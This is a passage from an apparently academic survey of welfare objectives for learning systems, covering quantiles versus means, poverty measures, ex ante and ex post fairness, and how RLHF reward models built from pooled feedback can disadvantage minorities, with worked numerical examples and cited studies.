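To raise the fifth-lowest utility to x, a system has to bring six people up to x. The total cost is lowest if it chooses the six who cost least to help, so the people it leaves out are always those who cost most. If the objective is the second-lowest utility, the system leaves out only one of the two people at cost 4, and everyone else gets a utility of 4.29.

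Maximising the mean also neglects the four people who take the most resources to help, but it still counts their losses. If one more unit would spare one of them a loss of 100, a system that maximises the mean would use it, whereas one that maximises the median would not, because that person would still be below the fifth rank and the median would not change.

The lower-tail mean does not fully protect people here either. Raising all ten people by one point takes 18 units and adds 5 points to the total of the worst-off half. Leaving out the two people who need the most units per point takes only 10 units and adds 3 points, which is slightly more per unit. If the objective covers only the worst-off two-fifths or fewer, everyone gets 3.33 points.

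### Counting people below a line

Maximising a quantile is closely related to minimising the number of people below a fixed line, the reverse problem that Manski studied for gambles. The utility at rank k is at least x exactly when no more than k − 1 people are below x. The best achievable utility at rank k is therefore the highest line for which some policy leaves no more than k − 1 people below it. The smallest achievable number of people below each line thus determines the highest achievable value of every quantile.

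Suppose 60 units are shared among ten people, and each unit raises any recipient's outcome by one. Maximizing the number of people who reach a line of 10 produces the same division as maximizing the median, since only six people can reach that line. A line of 6 produces equal division. With a line of 7, eight people can reach it using 56 units, and the count stays the same however the other 4 units are used.

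*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes the same problem with anti-poverty budgets. If the money left over is too little to lift anyone else above the poverty line, a policymaker judged by the number of poor people has no incentive to spend it on the poorest. The handbook also describes a price rise that helps producers just below the line but hurts people in severe poverty. The number of poor people would probably fall, which counts in favour of the price rise by that measure.

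Amartya Sen criticised such counts in *Poverty* (Sen, 1976). He argued that a measure of poverty should rise when a poor person's income falls, and also when income is transferred from a poor person to someone richer. The headcount ratio, the share of people below the poverty line, meets neither condition. Sen noted that a debate about whether rural poverty in India had increased relied almost entirely on this ratio.

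*Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* (Bourguignon and Fields, 1990) works out how a government should spend a fixed budget to minimise poverty if it can give any amount to any poor person. To minimise the headcount, the number of people below the poverty line, it should give the money to those just below the line, because they are the cheapest to lift over it. In the model, the government cannot take money from anyone. If it could, taking money from the poorest to lift others over the line would reduce the headcount further.

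Other measures lead to different policies. Minimising the total shortfall below the line gives no reason to favour any poor person over another, as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach it. If the measure squares each person's shortfall before adding them up, the money goes to the poorest first. Sen's own index combines three quantities:

S = H[I + (1 − I)G]

H is the headcount ratio, I is the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the poverty line, and G is the Gini coefficient of inequality among them. Bourguignon and Fields show that minimising this index can favour splitting the money. In their example, 10 people in a population of 100 are below a poverty line of $20. One has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The government has $10.10 to spend.

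| Who gets the money | Incomes of the ten afterwards | Still below the line | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest first | nine at about $10.02, one at $19.90 | 10 | 0.0494 |
| Those nearest the line | one at $0.10, seven at $10, two at $20 | 8 | 0.0493 |
| Both | nine at about $10.01, one at $20 | 9 | 0.0450 |

Minimising the number of people below the line leaves one person with ten cents. Splitting the money leaves one more person below the line but raises the first person's income to about $10.

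Still, falling below a line can make a real difference to someone's life. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, use Adam Smith's example of a labourer who would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. On their reading, someone slightly short of the price suffers the full shame. They therefore add a fixed loss for being poor to a loss that grows with the shortfall.

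In the class of measures they study, only those that include a fixed loss for being below the poverty line can make it best to split a budget between the poorest people and those nearest the line. This is a reason for the designer of a learning system to add a jump at the line to each person's utility function. The designer can then apply the mean or the lower-tail mean to those utilities while still taking into account how far each person falls below the line.

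### Strong Pareto and the transfer principle

Strong Pareto requires a score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle covers transfers of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one that keep the total the same and narrow the gap between them. A weak version requires that such a transfer never lower the score, and a strict version requires that it raise the score.

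A weighted average of quantiles satisfies strong Pareto when every rank has a positive weight. It satisfies the weak transfer principle when the weights never increase with rank, and the strict version when they always decrease.

| Objective | Strong Pareto | Weak transfer principle | Strict transfer principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median, or any quantile above the lowest rank | No | No | No |
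| Lower-tail mean, with α below 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes | No |
| Gini welfare with strictly falling, positive weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average square root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are not weighted averages of quantiles, but both satisfy all three conditions.

The median can fall when a better-off person gives to the worst-off person. If three people have 0, 10 and 10, and the second gives 4 units to the first, they end up with 4, 6 and 10, and the median drops from 10 to 6. Reversing the transfer raises the median again but leaves the worst-off person with nothing. The value at any rank k above the lowest falls in the same way if k − 1 people start with 0, everyone else starts with 10, and someone with 10 gives 4 units to someone with 0. Maximin is therefore the only rule based on a single rank that satisfies the weak transfer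 principle, which answers a question Endriss sets as an exercise.

Fan and colleagues point out that a transfer raises the lower-tail mean only when it crosses rank α, from someone above it to someone below. If the worst-off fifth of a population of 100 has 120 units in total, the score is 6 whether all twenty people have 6 or one has 0 and the others have about 6.32. The lower-tail mean does not depend on who bears the losses within the tail, just as the mean does not depend on who bears them across the whole population. A smaller α makes the tail smaller but leaves more people above it, whose losses the score does not count.

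### When a low quantile helps the people below it

In the ten-person example, the system can choose each person's share separately. Many policies can't do this, and changes that raise the quantile may then also help people below it. Fan and colleagues simulate a treatment in a population of one million, where each person has a characteristic X spread evenly between 0 and 1. The treatment changes a person's outcome by 3 − 5X on average, so its average effect is positive when X is below 0.6. It also at least doubles the spread of outcomes among people with the same X. The policymaker can choose only a cutoff and must treat everyone whose X is at or below it.

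The cutoff that maximises the mean produces the widest distribution of outcomes, followed in order by those that maximise standard Gini welfare, the 0.1-quantile, and the mean of the worst-off tenth. Maximising the 0.1-quantile therefore makes very bad outcomes rarer than maximising the mean does, even though it gives them no weight. That protection depends on how restricted the policy is, because a system that could treat each person differently would have more ways to raise the quantile at the expense of the people below it.

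Fan and colleagues also use data from an experiment on job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. They find that choosing whom to train by the overall mean, or by the mean of the bottom 80%, can cause substantial welfare losses for the bottom 25%. Policies that target the bottom 25% or 30% perform more consistently across the objectives in the study. So even maximising the lower-tail mean can cause losses for the poorest if α is large.

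### Gains above the quantile

A quantile leaves out gains above its rank as well as losses below it. In a population of 100, the median does not change when outcomes change for the 49 people below the chosen rank or the 50 above it, as long as nobody crosses that rank. At τ = 0.05, those numbers are four and 95. Lowering τ therefore leaves out fewer people's losses but more people's gains.

The loss can be large. Suppose one policy leaves fifty people at 10 and raises the other fifty to 1,000. Its median is 10, so policy D, which gives everyone 10.5, ranks higher. Under D, the first fifty people each get half a unit more, and the other fifty each get 989.5 units less. The mean of the worst-off fifth and maximin also rank D higher.

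Ignoring gains at the top also makes the median resist utility monsters. The lower-tail mean resists them too. Under policy C, the worst-off fifth average 5 however much the single winner gains, so a designer can exclude the winner's gains without excluding losses at the bottom.

Unlike the lower-tail mean, a quantile needs no common unit of utility, but for the same reason it cannot limit the size of a loss. An increasing function applied to everyone's utility can turn a fall from 10 to −5 into a fall of any size without changing anyone's rank. A rule whose rankings never change under such functions cannot weigh the size of one person's loss against another's gain. Maximin and leximin cannot do so either, but they protect the worst off by giving the lowest rank absolute priority.

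## Levels, changes and chance: which distribution the quantile is taken over

"Maximise the median" is an incomplete objective until the designer chooses which numbers to take the median of. These could be each person's expected utility, everyone's results in a single run, the pooled results of many runs, or each person's gain or loss. The choice can change whose losses a quantile ignores.

### Ten people and three kinds of bad luck

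In their theory of quantile welfare, Manski and Mullahy treat each person's outcome under a policy as certain, but this assumption rarely holds for a learning system.

Suppose a system serves ten people. Under policy P1, the same person gets 0 in every run and the other nine get 10. Under P2, one person still gets 0 and the other nine get 10, but the person who gets 0 is chosen at random in each run. Under P3, there is a one-in-ten chance in each run that all ten people get 0, and otherwise they all get 10. Each policy has a mean of 9 and, in the long run, produces one 0 for every nine 10s.

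| Objective | How to calculate it | P1: fixed loser | P2: loser drawn each run | P3: shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of expected utilities | Average each person's results over runs, then take the median across people | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected median | Take the median across people in each run, then average over runs | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Pooled median | Take the median of all results from all people and runs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
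| Median of average welfare | Average across people in each run, then take the median over runs | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Only the median of expected utilities distinguishes P1 from P2, and it ranks P1, where the loser is fixed, higher. The draw in P2 gives everyone a one-in-ten risk of loss, which lowers the median from 10 to 9. In P1, one person below the median bears the whole loss, so the median stays at 10.

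A low enough quantile reverses this ranking. If m of n people lose, the τ-quantile of expected utilities is higher with a draw when m is at least τn, and higher with fixed losers when m is smaller. At τ = 0.1, for example, it is 0 under P1, which has fixed losers, and 9 under P2, which uses a draw. The mean of the worst-off fifth is also higher with the draw, at 9 compared with 5.

### Risk-sensitive training on average welfare

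The median of average welfare corresponds to a shortcut in which designers average everyone's rewards at each step, then train on the result with a risk-sensitive algorithm. Such an algorithm maximises a low quantile or the lower-tail mean of the return instead of its expected value. Because the return is now average welfare, which is 9 in every run of P1, every quantile and lower-tail mean over runs is also 9. However risk-averse the algorithm is, it would therefore rank P1 above a policy that gave all ten people 8.9 for certain.

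Averaging over a large population removes most of the risk, even when people's luck varies. Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of getting 0 instead of 10. Average welfare has an expected value of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Its 0.05-quantile is about 8.95, so maximising that quantile is almost the same as maximising the mean.

The shortcut guards against losses that hit many people at once. At τ = 0.05, P3 scores 0 and P1 scores 9. But this gives designers a reason to replace a shared risk with a loss that always falls on the same person. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) cites Keeney's similar point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some individuals. To protect a minority, designers have to keep people's returns separate until they apply a rule that gives weight to the worst off.

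### Before or after the draw

An ex ante judgement, which uses people's prospects, can conflict with an ex post one, which uses the results. Suppose three people each have a utility of 5, and a policy would give 18 to one of them, drawn at random, and 0 to the other two. Everyone's expected utility rises to 6, so the median of expected utilities rises too. But whoever wins, the median of the actual utilities falls to 0. The median of expected utilities therefore doesn't protect against a few people gaining at everyone else's expense when the winners are drawn at random.

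Rules that favour the worst off have the same problem when designers apply them to expected utilities. In this example, the lowest expected utility also rises from 5 to 6. Fleurbaey describes a change in climate that will benefit either the high or the low latitudes and harm the other, leaving a much worse distribution of well-being in either case. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

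He proposes tests for a better rule. One test, dominance, is that a policy must not rank above another if its result is worse in every run. Another applies when everyone always has the same utility as everyone else. The population then resembles one person taking a risk, so the ranking should follow expected utility.

The median of expected utilities fails the dominance test, as the three-person draw shows. The pooled median and the median of average welfare fail the test for shared risks, because they rank P3 above a guaranteed 9.5 for everyone. The expected median passes both tests. It belongs to the class of rules Fleurbaey defends. For each run, these rules find the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then they average those levels over runs. Power means calculated within each run also belong to this class. But a rule can pass both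 tests without protecting a minority. The expected median is 10 under both P1 and P2, and it would still be 10 if each run's loser got −1,000.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, a 2026 paper on where to place a facility, compares the longest expected journey for any one person with the expected length of the longest journey. Suppose one resident lives at each end of a mile-long road. Choosing which end to build at by tossing a coin gives each resident an expected journey of half a mile, the same as building in the middle. But whichever way the coin lands, one of them has to travel the full mile. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example of an allocation in which nobody envies anyone else's prospects beforehand, but the chance that nobody is envious once the outcomes are known is less than 1%.

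Siddique and colleagues argue that fair reinforcement learning requires applying the welfare function to expected returns. Kim and colleagues give more useful guidance, which is to use expected returns when a policy runs many times and people's rewards add up, and welfare within each run when a single run matters most. Over 100 runs of P2, each person can expect to lose about ten times and finish with about 900. A patient waiting for a transplant goes through only one run, so a good average over other possible runs doesn't help them.

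The order of averaging and taking the minimum also affects what a system can guarantee. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a planner who divides a fixed budget among people arriving one at a time. The planner knows the odds but learns how much each person would benefit only when that person arrives, and must set their share immediately. If the aim is to maximise the lowest expected utility, the planner can always achieve at least half of what someone who knew the future could. If the aim is to maximise the expected value of the lowest utility, the guarantee for n people falls to 1/n, or a tenth for ten people, which an equal split already achieves.

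### Diamond's argument for fair lotteries

The comparison of P1 and P2 bears on Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that the mean does not favour a fair draw over a fixed loser. In Fleurbaey's version, only one of two people can have a prize, and the winner gets 4 while the loser gets 0. If Ann is given the prize outright, her expected utility is 4 and Bob's is 0. If a coin is tossed, each has an expected utility of 2. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a fair chance.

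For two people, the median as defined earlier is the lower of the two utilities, so the median of expected utilities favours the toss by 2 to 0. For ten people with one loser, it favours fixing who loses over choosing the loser at random, by 10 to 9. A median objective therefore agrees with Diamond when at least half the population loses, but not when the losers are a minority.

One reply to Diamond, which Fleurbaey attributes to the philosopher John Broome, is that the utilities in the example are incomplete. If a fair chance matters to Bob, losing after a toss is better for him than losing without one, and his utility should be higher to reflect that. The reply saves utilitarianism from the objection, but records of who received help do not show who had a chance of receiving it, so anyone who designs a reward would have to add the value of that chance.

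Another objection is that the argument applies again after every toss. Once Ann has won, a second toss would make the expected utilities equal again. Fleurbaey reports that the economists Epstein and Segal answer this by letting the decision depend on the past. Bob has already had his chance, so another toss is not needed.

Institutions accept some lotteries of this kind. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomised experiments, where everyone has the same chance of a treatment but only some receive it. It also quotes the economists Atkinson and Stiglitz, who reported that some people consider ex ante welfare unacceptable, and even unconstitutional, as a basis for taxation.

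### Policies that need randomness and a memory

Maximin, like Gini welfare, can require a policy that chooses at random. In the simplest example from Cousins and colleagues, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 to the first beneficiary and nothing to the second, and the other does the reverse. Under maximin, the best policy with fixed probabilities takes each action half the time, because always taking the same action leaves one beneficiary with nothing.

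Policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves a policy by looking one step ahead, can fail to find this answer. If the discount factor is at least ½ and it starts with a policy that always favours the first beneficiary, it switches to always favouring the second, then back again, and keeps alternating between the two.

A median objective can also require randomness, but it may give someone no chance of benefiting. Suppose there are three people, and each of three actions gives 1 to a different person and 0 to the others. Maximin gives each action a probability of ⅓. The median expected utility is highest when a coin toss decides between two of the actions, which gives the three people expected utilities of ½, ½ and 0. Making all three actions equally likely would lower the median from ½ to ⅓.

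The best policy can also depend on where a run started. In another example from Cousins and colleagues, one beneficiary receives a head start before the repeated choice begins. If the head start is worth 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, the system has to favour the other beneficiary two-thirds of the time to give both the same total of 6. If that beneficiary had received the head start instead, the probabilities would be reversed, even though the system faces the same choice from then on.

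An auditor therefore cannot tell from a single action whether the system is treating people fairly. The system also cannot make a new plan at every step as if starting fresh, because it would never make up for one beneficiary's head start. But if it always plans from the original starting point, it will keep favouring the other beneficiary long after the head start no longer matters.

### Levels and changes

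Quantiles can be ambiguous even when every outcome is certain. Suppose three people have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a policy changes them to 3, 1 and 2. The median level is 2 before and after, but the individual changes are +2, −1 and −1, so the median change is −1. Comparing median levels does not reveal that two of the three people lose. Means don't have this discrepancy, because the mean change always equals the change in the mean.

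Manski and Mullahy compare quantiles of levels, as clinical researchers often do when they compare median survival times. A quantile of levels gives each distribution a single score, so the ranking is consistent. Ranking by quantiles of changes can produce a cycle. If three people's outcomes move from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 1), two people gain 1 and one loses 2, so the median change is +1. Moving on to (3, 1, 2) also has a median change of +1, and so does returning to (1, 2, 3). A designer who updates the baseline after each step would approve all three moves and end up where they began.

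### The quantile of individual treatment effects

Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, use changes to decide who should receive a treatment such as job training. They group people by recorded characteristics and consider the distribution of individual treatment effects in each group, where a person's effect is their outcome with treatment minus their outcome without it. They then choose which groups to treat to maximise a population average, in which each treated person contributes the τ-quantile of their group's effects and each untreated person contributes zero. With no limit on the number of treatments, the best rule is to treat a group whenever its τ-quantile is at least zero.

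Cui and Han are concerned with groups in which a few people gain so much that the average effect is positive although most lose. At τ = 0.5, the rule matches a majority vote in which people vote for the treatment if they gain from it. A lower τ requires a larger majority, so at τ = 0.25 at least three-quarters of the group must gain. They call a policymaker with a low τ "prudent" and one with a high τ "negligent".

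They reject the difference between quantiles of levels because the person at a given rank with treatment may not be the person at that rank without it. However, the quantile of individual effects is hard to measure in practice, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Even a perfect experiment gives only the two separate distributions of outcomes.

Suppose an experiment finds utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in equal shares among both treated and untreated people. The treatment may affect nobody, in which case the median effect is 0. It may instead move people from 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, for a median effect of −1, or from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, for a median effect of +1. No amount of data of this kind can show which is true.

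Cui and Han therefore work with bounds:

1. From the data, they estimate the distribution of outcomes with and without treatment for each kind of person.
2. They calculate the lowest and highest values of the quantile, L and U, that any pairing of the two distributions allows.
3. If both bounds are positive, they treat. If both are negative, they do not.
4. If zero lies between the bounds, they minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best decision. This means treating if U is further from zero than L. If the rule may randomise, it means treating with probability U/(U − L).

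The bounds are often too wide to be informative, but researchers can narrow them by adding assumptions. Cui and Han's main assumption is that people who would do well with treatment tend to do well without it. For one worker in their job-training data, the bounds on the 0.25-quantile are −7.17 and 3.69 without this assumption and 0.13 and 0.44 with it, which changes the decision from no training to training. For another worker, the bounds change from 3.7 and 15.12 to −3.21 and −1.19. An extra assumption should only narrow the range, so at least one of this worker's two pairs must contain a large error.

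The method behaves more as intended in data on 5,735 critically ill patients, where the treatment is a diagnostic heart catheter and the outcome is days of survival, up to 30. Raising τ increases use of the catheter, whereas decisions based on quantiles of levels show no clear trend. Decisions based on the median effect are very similar to those based on the average effect, which suggests that the averages did not depend on a few extreme cases.

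### Which version detects a sacrifice

Whether a policy sacrifices a minority depends on how particular people fare relative to a baseline. People can swap places without changing the distribution of levels, so a quantile of levels cannot show whether this has happened. A quantile of changes can show it only if τ is low. The median change is +2 under policy A and +1 under policy B, although each policy takes ten people far below their baseline. The τ-quantile of changes is zero or more exactly when fewer than a share τ of people lose. To ensure that nobody loses, τ must be at most 1/n, which is equivalent to setting each person's floor at their baseline utility.

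Cui and Han's method protects a minority better when the minority's members share a recorded characteristic. If policy B's ten losers form their own group and the system can treat groups differently, the rule withholds the policy from them and applies it to the other ninety. If nothing in the data distinguishes the ten, a median rule applies the policy to everyone.

Their framework also allows the lower-tail mean of changes, which reflects how much the worst-affected people lose. For the worst-affected fifth, it is −4 under policy A, −7 under B and +0.5 under D. Of these options, it measures sacrifice most directly, provided that utilities have a common unit. But it gives a rich person's loss the same weight as a poor person's. Cui and Han offer an alternative that counts only the changes of people whose baseline outcome is below a chosen level.

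Designers still have to decide whether to count changes in expected utility or changes in actual results. If policy A's ten losers are picked at random in each run, everyone's expected change is +0.8, but ten people each lose 10 in every run. When a loss is permanent, as with a death, only the actual results show who bore it.

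## What training on pooled human feedback does to minorities

Developers who train a language model with RLHF rarely choose a welfare function. They train the model on whatever reward best fits people's pooled comparisons. In the simplest case, this reward is closer to a majority vote than to people's average utility, so training can sacrifice a minority even when doing so lowers that average.

### From many people's choices to one reward

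Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer repeats this with many prompts and many people, and pools the choices.
3. A reward model learns to score responses. Training adjusts the scores so that σ(r₁ − r₂) matches the probability that people pick a response with score r₁ over one with score r₂, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
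4. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model.

Under the formula in step 3, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. The formula treats all the labels as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. If one response wins 70% of its comparisons with another, its lead is 0.85, whether everyone finds the two almost equally good or 70% of people always prefer the first and 30% always prefer the second.

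Asking for a single winner also loses information about which other responses people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, and picking a single winner would discard all but one. Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and historical points of view. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would also produce two or more majority-supported responses for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore shows how often a single winner leaves out acceptable responses, but not why people accepted them.

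### Counting wins instead of adding utilities

Labellers can differ in ways that the data do not record, such as who they are, what instructions they followed or what mood they were in. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these differences "hidden context". They prove that when labellers differ in these ways, scores learned from pooled feedback rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats on people's ballots.

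One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college. A minority of the students are low-income and care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, which are US government grants for students in need. Suppose 20 low-income students and 80 others have the utilities in the table, and everyone always picks the response they prefer.

| Response | Utility to each of the 80 | Utility to each of the 20 | Mean utility | Average share of rivals beaten |
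|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Grant information | 2 | 20 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Campus history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grant information has the highest mean value, but the reward model scores general advice highest because it wins more comparisons. Even if grant information were worth 2,000 to each low-income student instead of 20, the reward model would still score general advice highest.

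Siththaranjan and colleagues write both rules as an average over people of g(u), where u is a person's utility from a response. For the mean, g(u) is just u. For the Borda count, g(u) is the share of responses that give the person no more than u. If a person's utilities from all possible responses follow a bell curve, g is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. So, unlike with a square root, making a terrible response even worse for the people it harms barely lowers its score.

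The Borda count does not always favour the majority, though. Suppose the developer adds seven short notes on grants to the pool of responses. The low-income students rank them between grant information and general advice, and the other students rank them below grant information. General advice now beats 82% of its rivals on average and grant information beats 91%, so grant information wins. Yet 80% of the students prefer general advice to grant information, and general advice would win a majority vote against every other response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that RLHF inherits. Which group's preference prevails can therefore depend on which responses the developer sampled.

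When there are only two responses and people always pick the one they prefer, the Borda count is a majority vote. A response wins if the median change in utility from switching to it is positive. Pooled feedback then has the median's weakness rather than the mean's, because it ignores how much the losing side loses.

### How much a strong preference counts

People do not always pick the response they prefer. Someone who is nearly indifferent picks almost at random, while someone with a strong preference nearly always picks the same way, so a person's consistency gives some information about how strongly they feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examines how much of this information remains after feedback from many people is pooled.

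In the main example, 70% of users slightly prefer a new response to the existing one, with a gain of 1, and the other 30% lose M. Each user picks the new response with probability σ(gain), so the majority pick it 73% of the time. The table shows what happens as M rises.

| Loss to each minority user | Mean change in utility | Share of labels for the new response | Its lead in the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
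| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

In every row, the new response wins even though the mean falls. Once minority users pick the existing response every time, they cannot express a stronger objection. A weaker preference among the majority can still help the minority. If each majority user gained 0.5 instead of 1, they would choose the new response only 62% of the time. With M at 10, the new response would then get 44% of the labels and lose.

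Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result. They describe each user by a list of numbers for how much they care about each feature of a response, and assume that the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Pooled training then learns a weighted average of these lists instead of the plain average. A user's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is highest for someone who picks at random and close to zero for someone who always knows what they want, so more decisive users get less weight.

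In this model, pooling feedback caps each user's influence, roughly as a vote does. A user's influence is their weight multiplied by the strength of their preferences, and as that strength grows, the product levels off instead of falling to zero. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a user who cares ten times as much as someone with a strength of 1 has about 1.90 times the influence, and a user who cares a hundred times as much has 1.93 times. The conclusion that users with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit therefore overstates the effect.

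Like the median, this ceiling stops any single user from becoming a utility monster. But it disadvantages minorities with a lot at stake, because it is the same whether a user's strong preference comes from unusual taste or from a risk of serious harm.

The paper's proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the training loss so that it depends only on whether the reward model predicts the winner of each comparison, not on its confidence. Aouad and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank responses by mean utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. They also tested the estimator on simulated users calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry, and it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

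Symmetry fails when a small group cares intensely and everyone else cares a little. In the 70/30 example, the new response gets just over half of the labels, so the sign estimator also picks it. The method follows the majority on each pair of responses, so it agrees with the mean only when the majority does. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that recovering mean utility from such comparisons is impossible in general, so a developer who wants the mean needs either assumptions about people's tastes or other evidence of how much they stand to gain or lose.

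### Who gains and who loses

If RLHF departs from the utilitarian optimum, somebody usually gains. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much each person gains or loses compared with a system that picks between two responses at random. The method assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If people face the same mix of questions in training and in use, and the model picks responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts, everyone fares as well, on average, as they would if the system answered each question by drawing a labeller at random and following that person's choice.

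In the 70/30 example with a minority loss of 10, this model picks the new response 51.2% of the time. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Rule | Each majority user | Each minority user | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a random labeller | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Always pick the higher score | +0.5 | −5 | −1.15 |
| Maximise mean utility | −0.5 | +5 | +1.15 |
| Nobody worse off than under a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

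Following a randomly chosen labeller each time does little harm here because each response is chosen about half the time. The harm comes from training the language model hard on the learned score, since a slightly higher score then makes it choose the new response almost every time. The strength of the penalty in step 4 therefore affects how much the minority loses, even if the reward model stays the same.

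The table also shows that optimizing the mean creates its own losers. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same in data on 2,387 people who compared language models' responses. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices, then calculated how everyone would fare under RLHF, the utilitarian optimum and a rule that follows a random person's ideal policy. Under all three, some people would fare worse than under the random baseline.

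They then set floors on individual utility. The floors worked as intended, but the mean fell further as they rose, mostly because of a few people whose preferences could be satisfied only by greatly reducing other people's utility. In the 70/30 example, if everyone must do at least as well as under a coin toss, no one can do better. With many different questions, a system can more easily make up for a person's loss on one question by favouring them on another.

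Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random person can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible mean when the majority weakly opposes what a few people intensely want. They did not find this pattern in any of their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language models' responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which way to choose but differed in how strongly they felt.

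That is evidence against expecting the 70/30 problem everywhere, but it is limited because the researchers infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses. Someone who would lose their home and someone who firmly prefers short answers can be equally consistent, so data of this kind would understate the first person's stake.

### A separate reward model for each group

Developers who know which group each label came from can train a separate reward model for each group instead of pooling all the labels. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this and then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average scores. In principle, this protects a small group as much as a large one.

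In practice, a small group supplies few labels, so its reward model is inaccurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeats an experiment from the original paper in which a language model writes film reviews for a majority that prefers positive reviews and a minority that prefers concise ones. As the minority's share of the data fell, the reviews suited the minority less. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it reached some form of parity with the majority. A model trained on the true rewards did much better, so the problem lay in estimating the minority's preferences rather than in the maximin objective itself.

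SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, assumes that groups care about the same underlying traits in different proportions. It learns the traits from everyone's labels and only the proportions separately for each group, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate for a group with few labels. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, it beat MaxMin-RLHF on the minority's scores, and its win rate was up to 20% higher. The advantage was clearest when the minority was small. The method helps a group less if it cares about something nobody else does, because the other groups' labels then contain little information about it.

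Both methods have another problem, which follows from the formula in step 3. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so we can add a constant to all of a group's scores without changing how well they fit its labels. But maximin compares the scores themselves across groups. Suppose one group scores two responses 0 and 2, and another scores them 3 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the second wins. If we add 5 to the first group's scores, the lowest scores become 3 and 1, and the first response wins. Developers have to fix a common zero in some other way, for example by giving every group a score of 0 for the original model's answers.

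### Guarantees for every named group

People belong to many groups at once, and a separate model for every combination of traits such as age, sex and expertise would leave very little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method called GLHF for overlapping groups. It keeps a mix of responses for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. After a user compares responses, it updates all of that user's groups.

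They measure the result by "distortion", which is a group's average utility under the best single mix of responses for that group, divided by its average utility under the policy actually used. A distortion of 1.25 means the group could have had 25% more. Their theorem limits distortion for all the named groups at once, given enough comparisons. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people pick the response they prefer, the limit approaches

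(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because perfectly consistent choices don't show how strong a preference is. Brodkey and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a better limit in every case, although the distortion approaches 1 if a group's members share a favourite response.

Their first experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each method used one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used held-back ratings to measure how six overlapping groups fared. In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

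| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with named groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning from human feedback, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with no groups except the whole population | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

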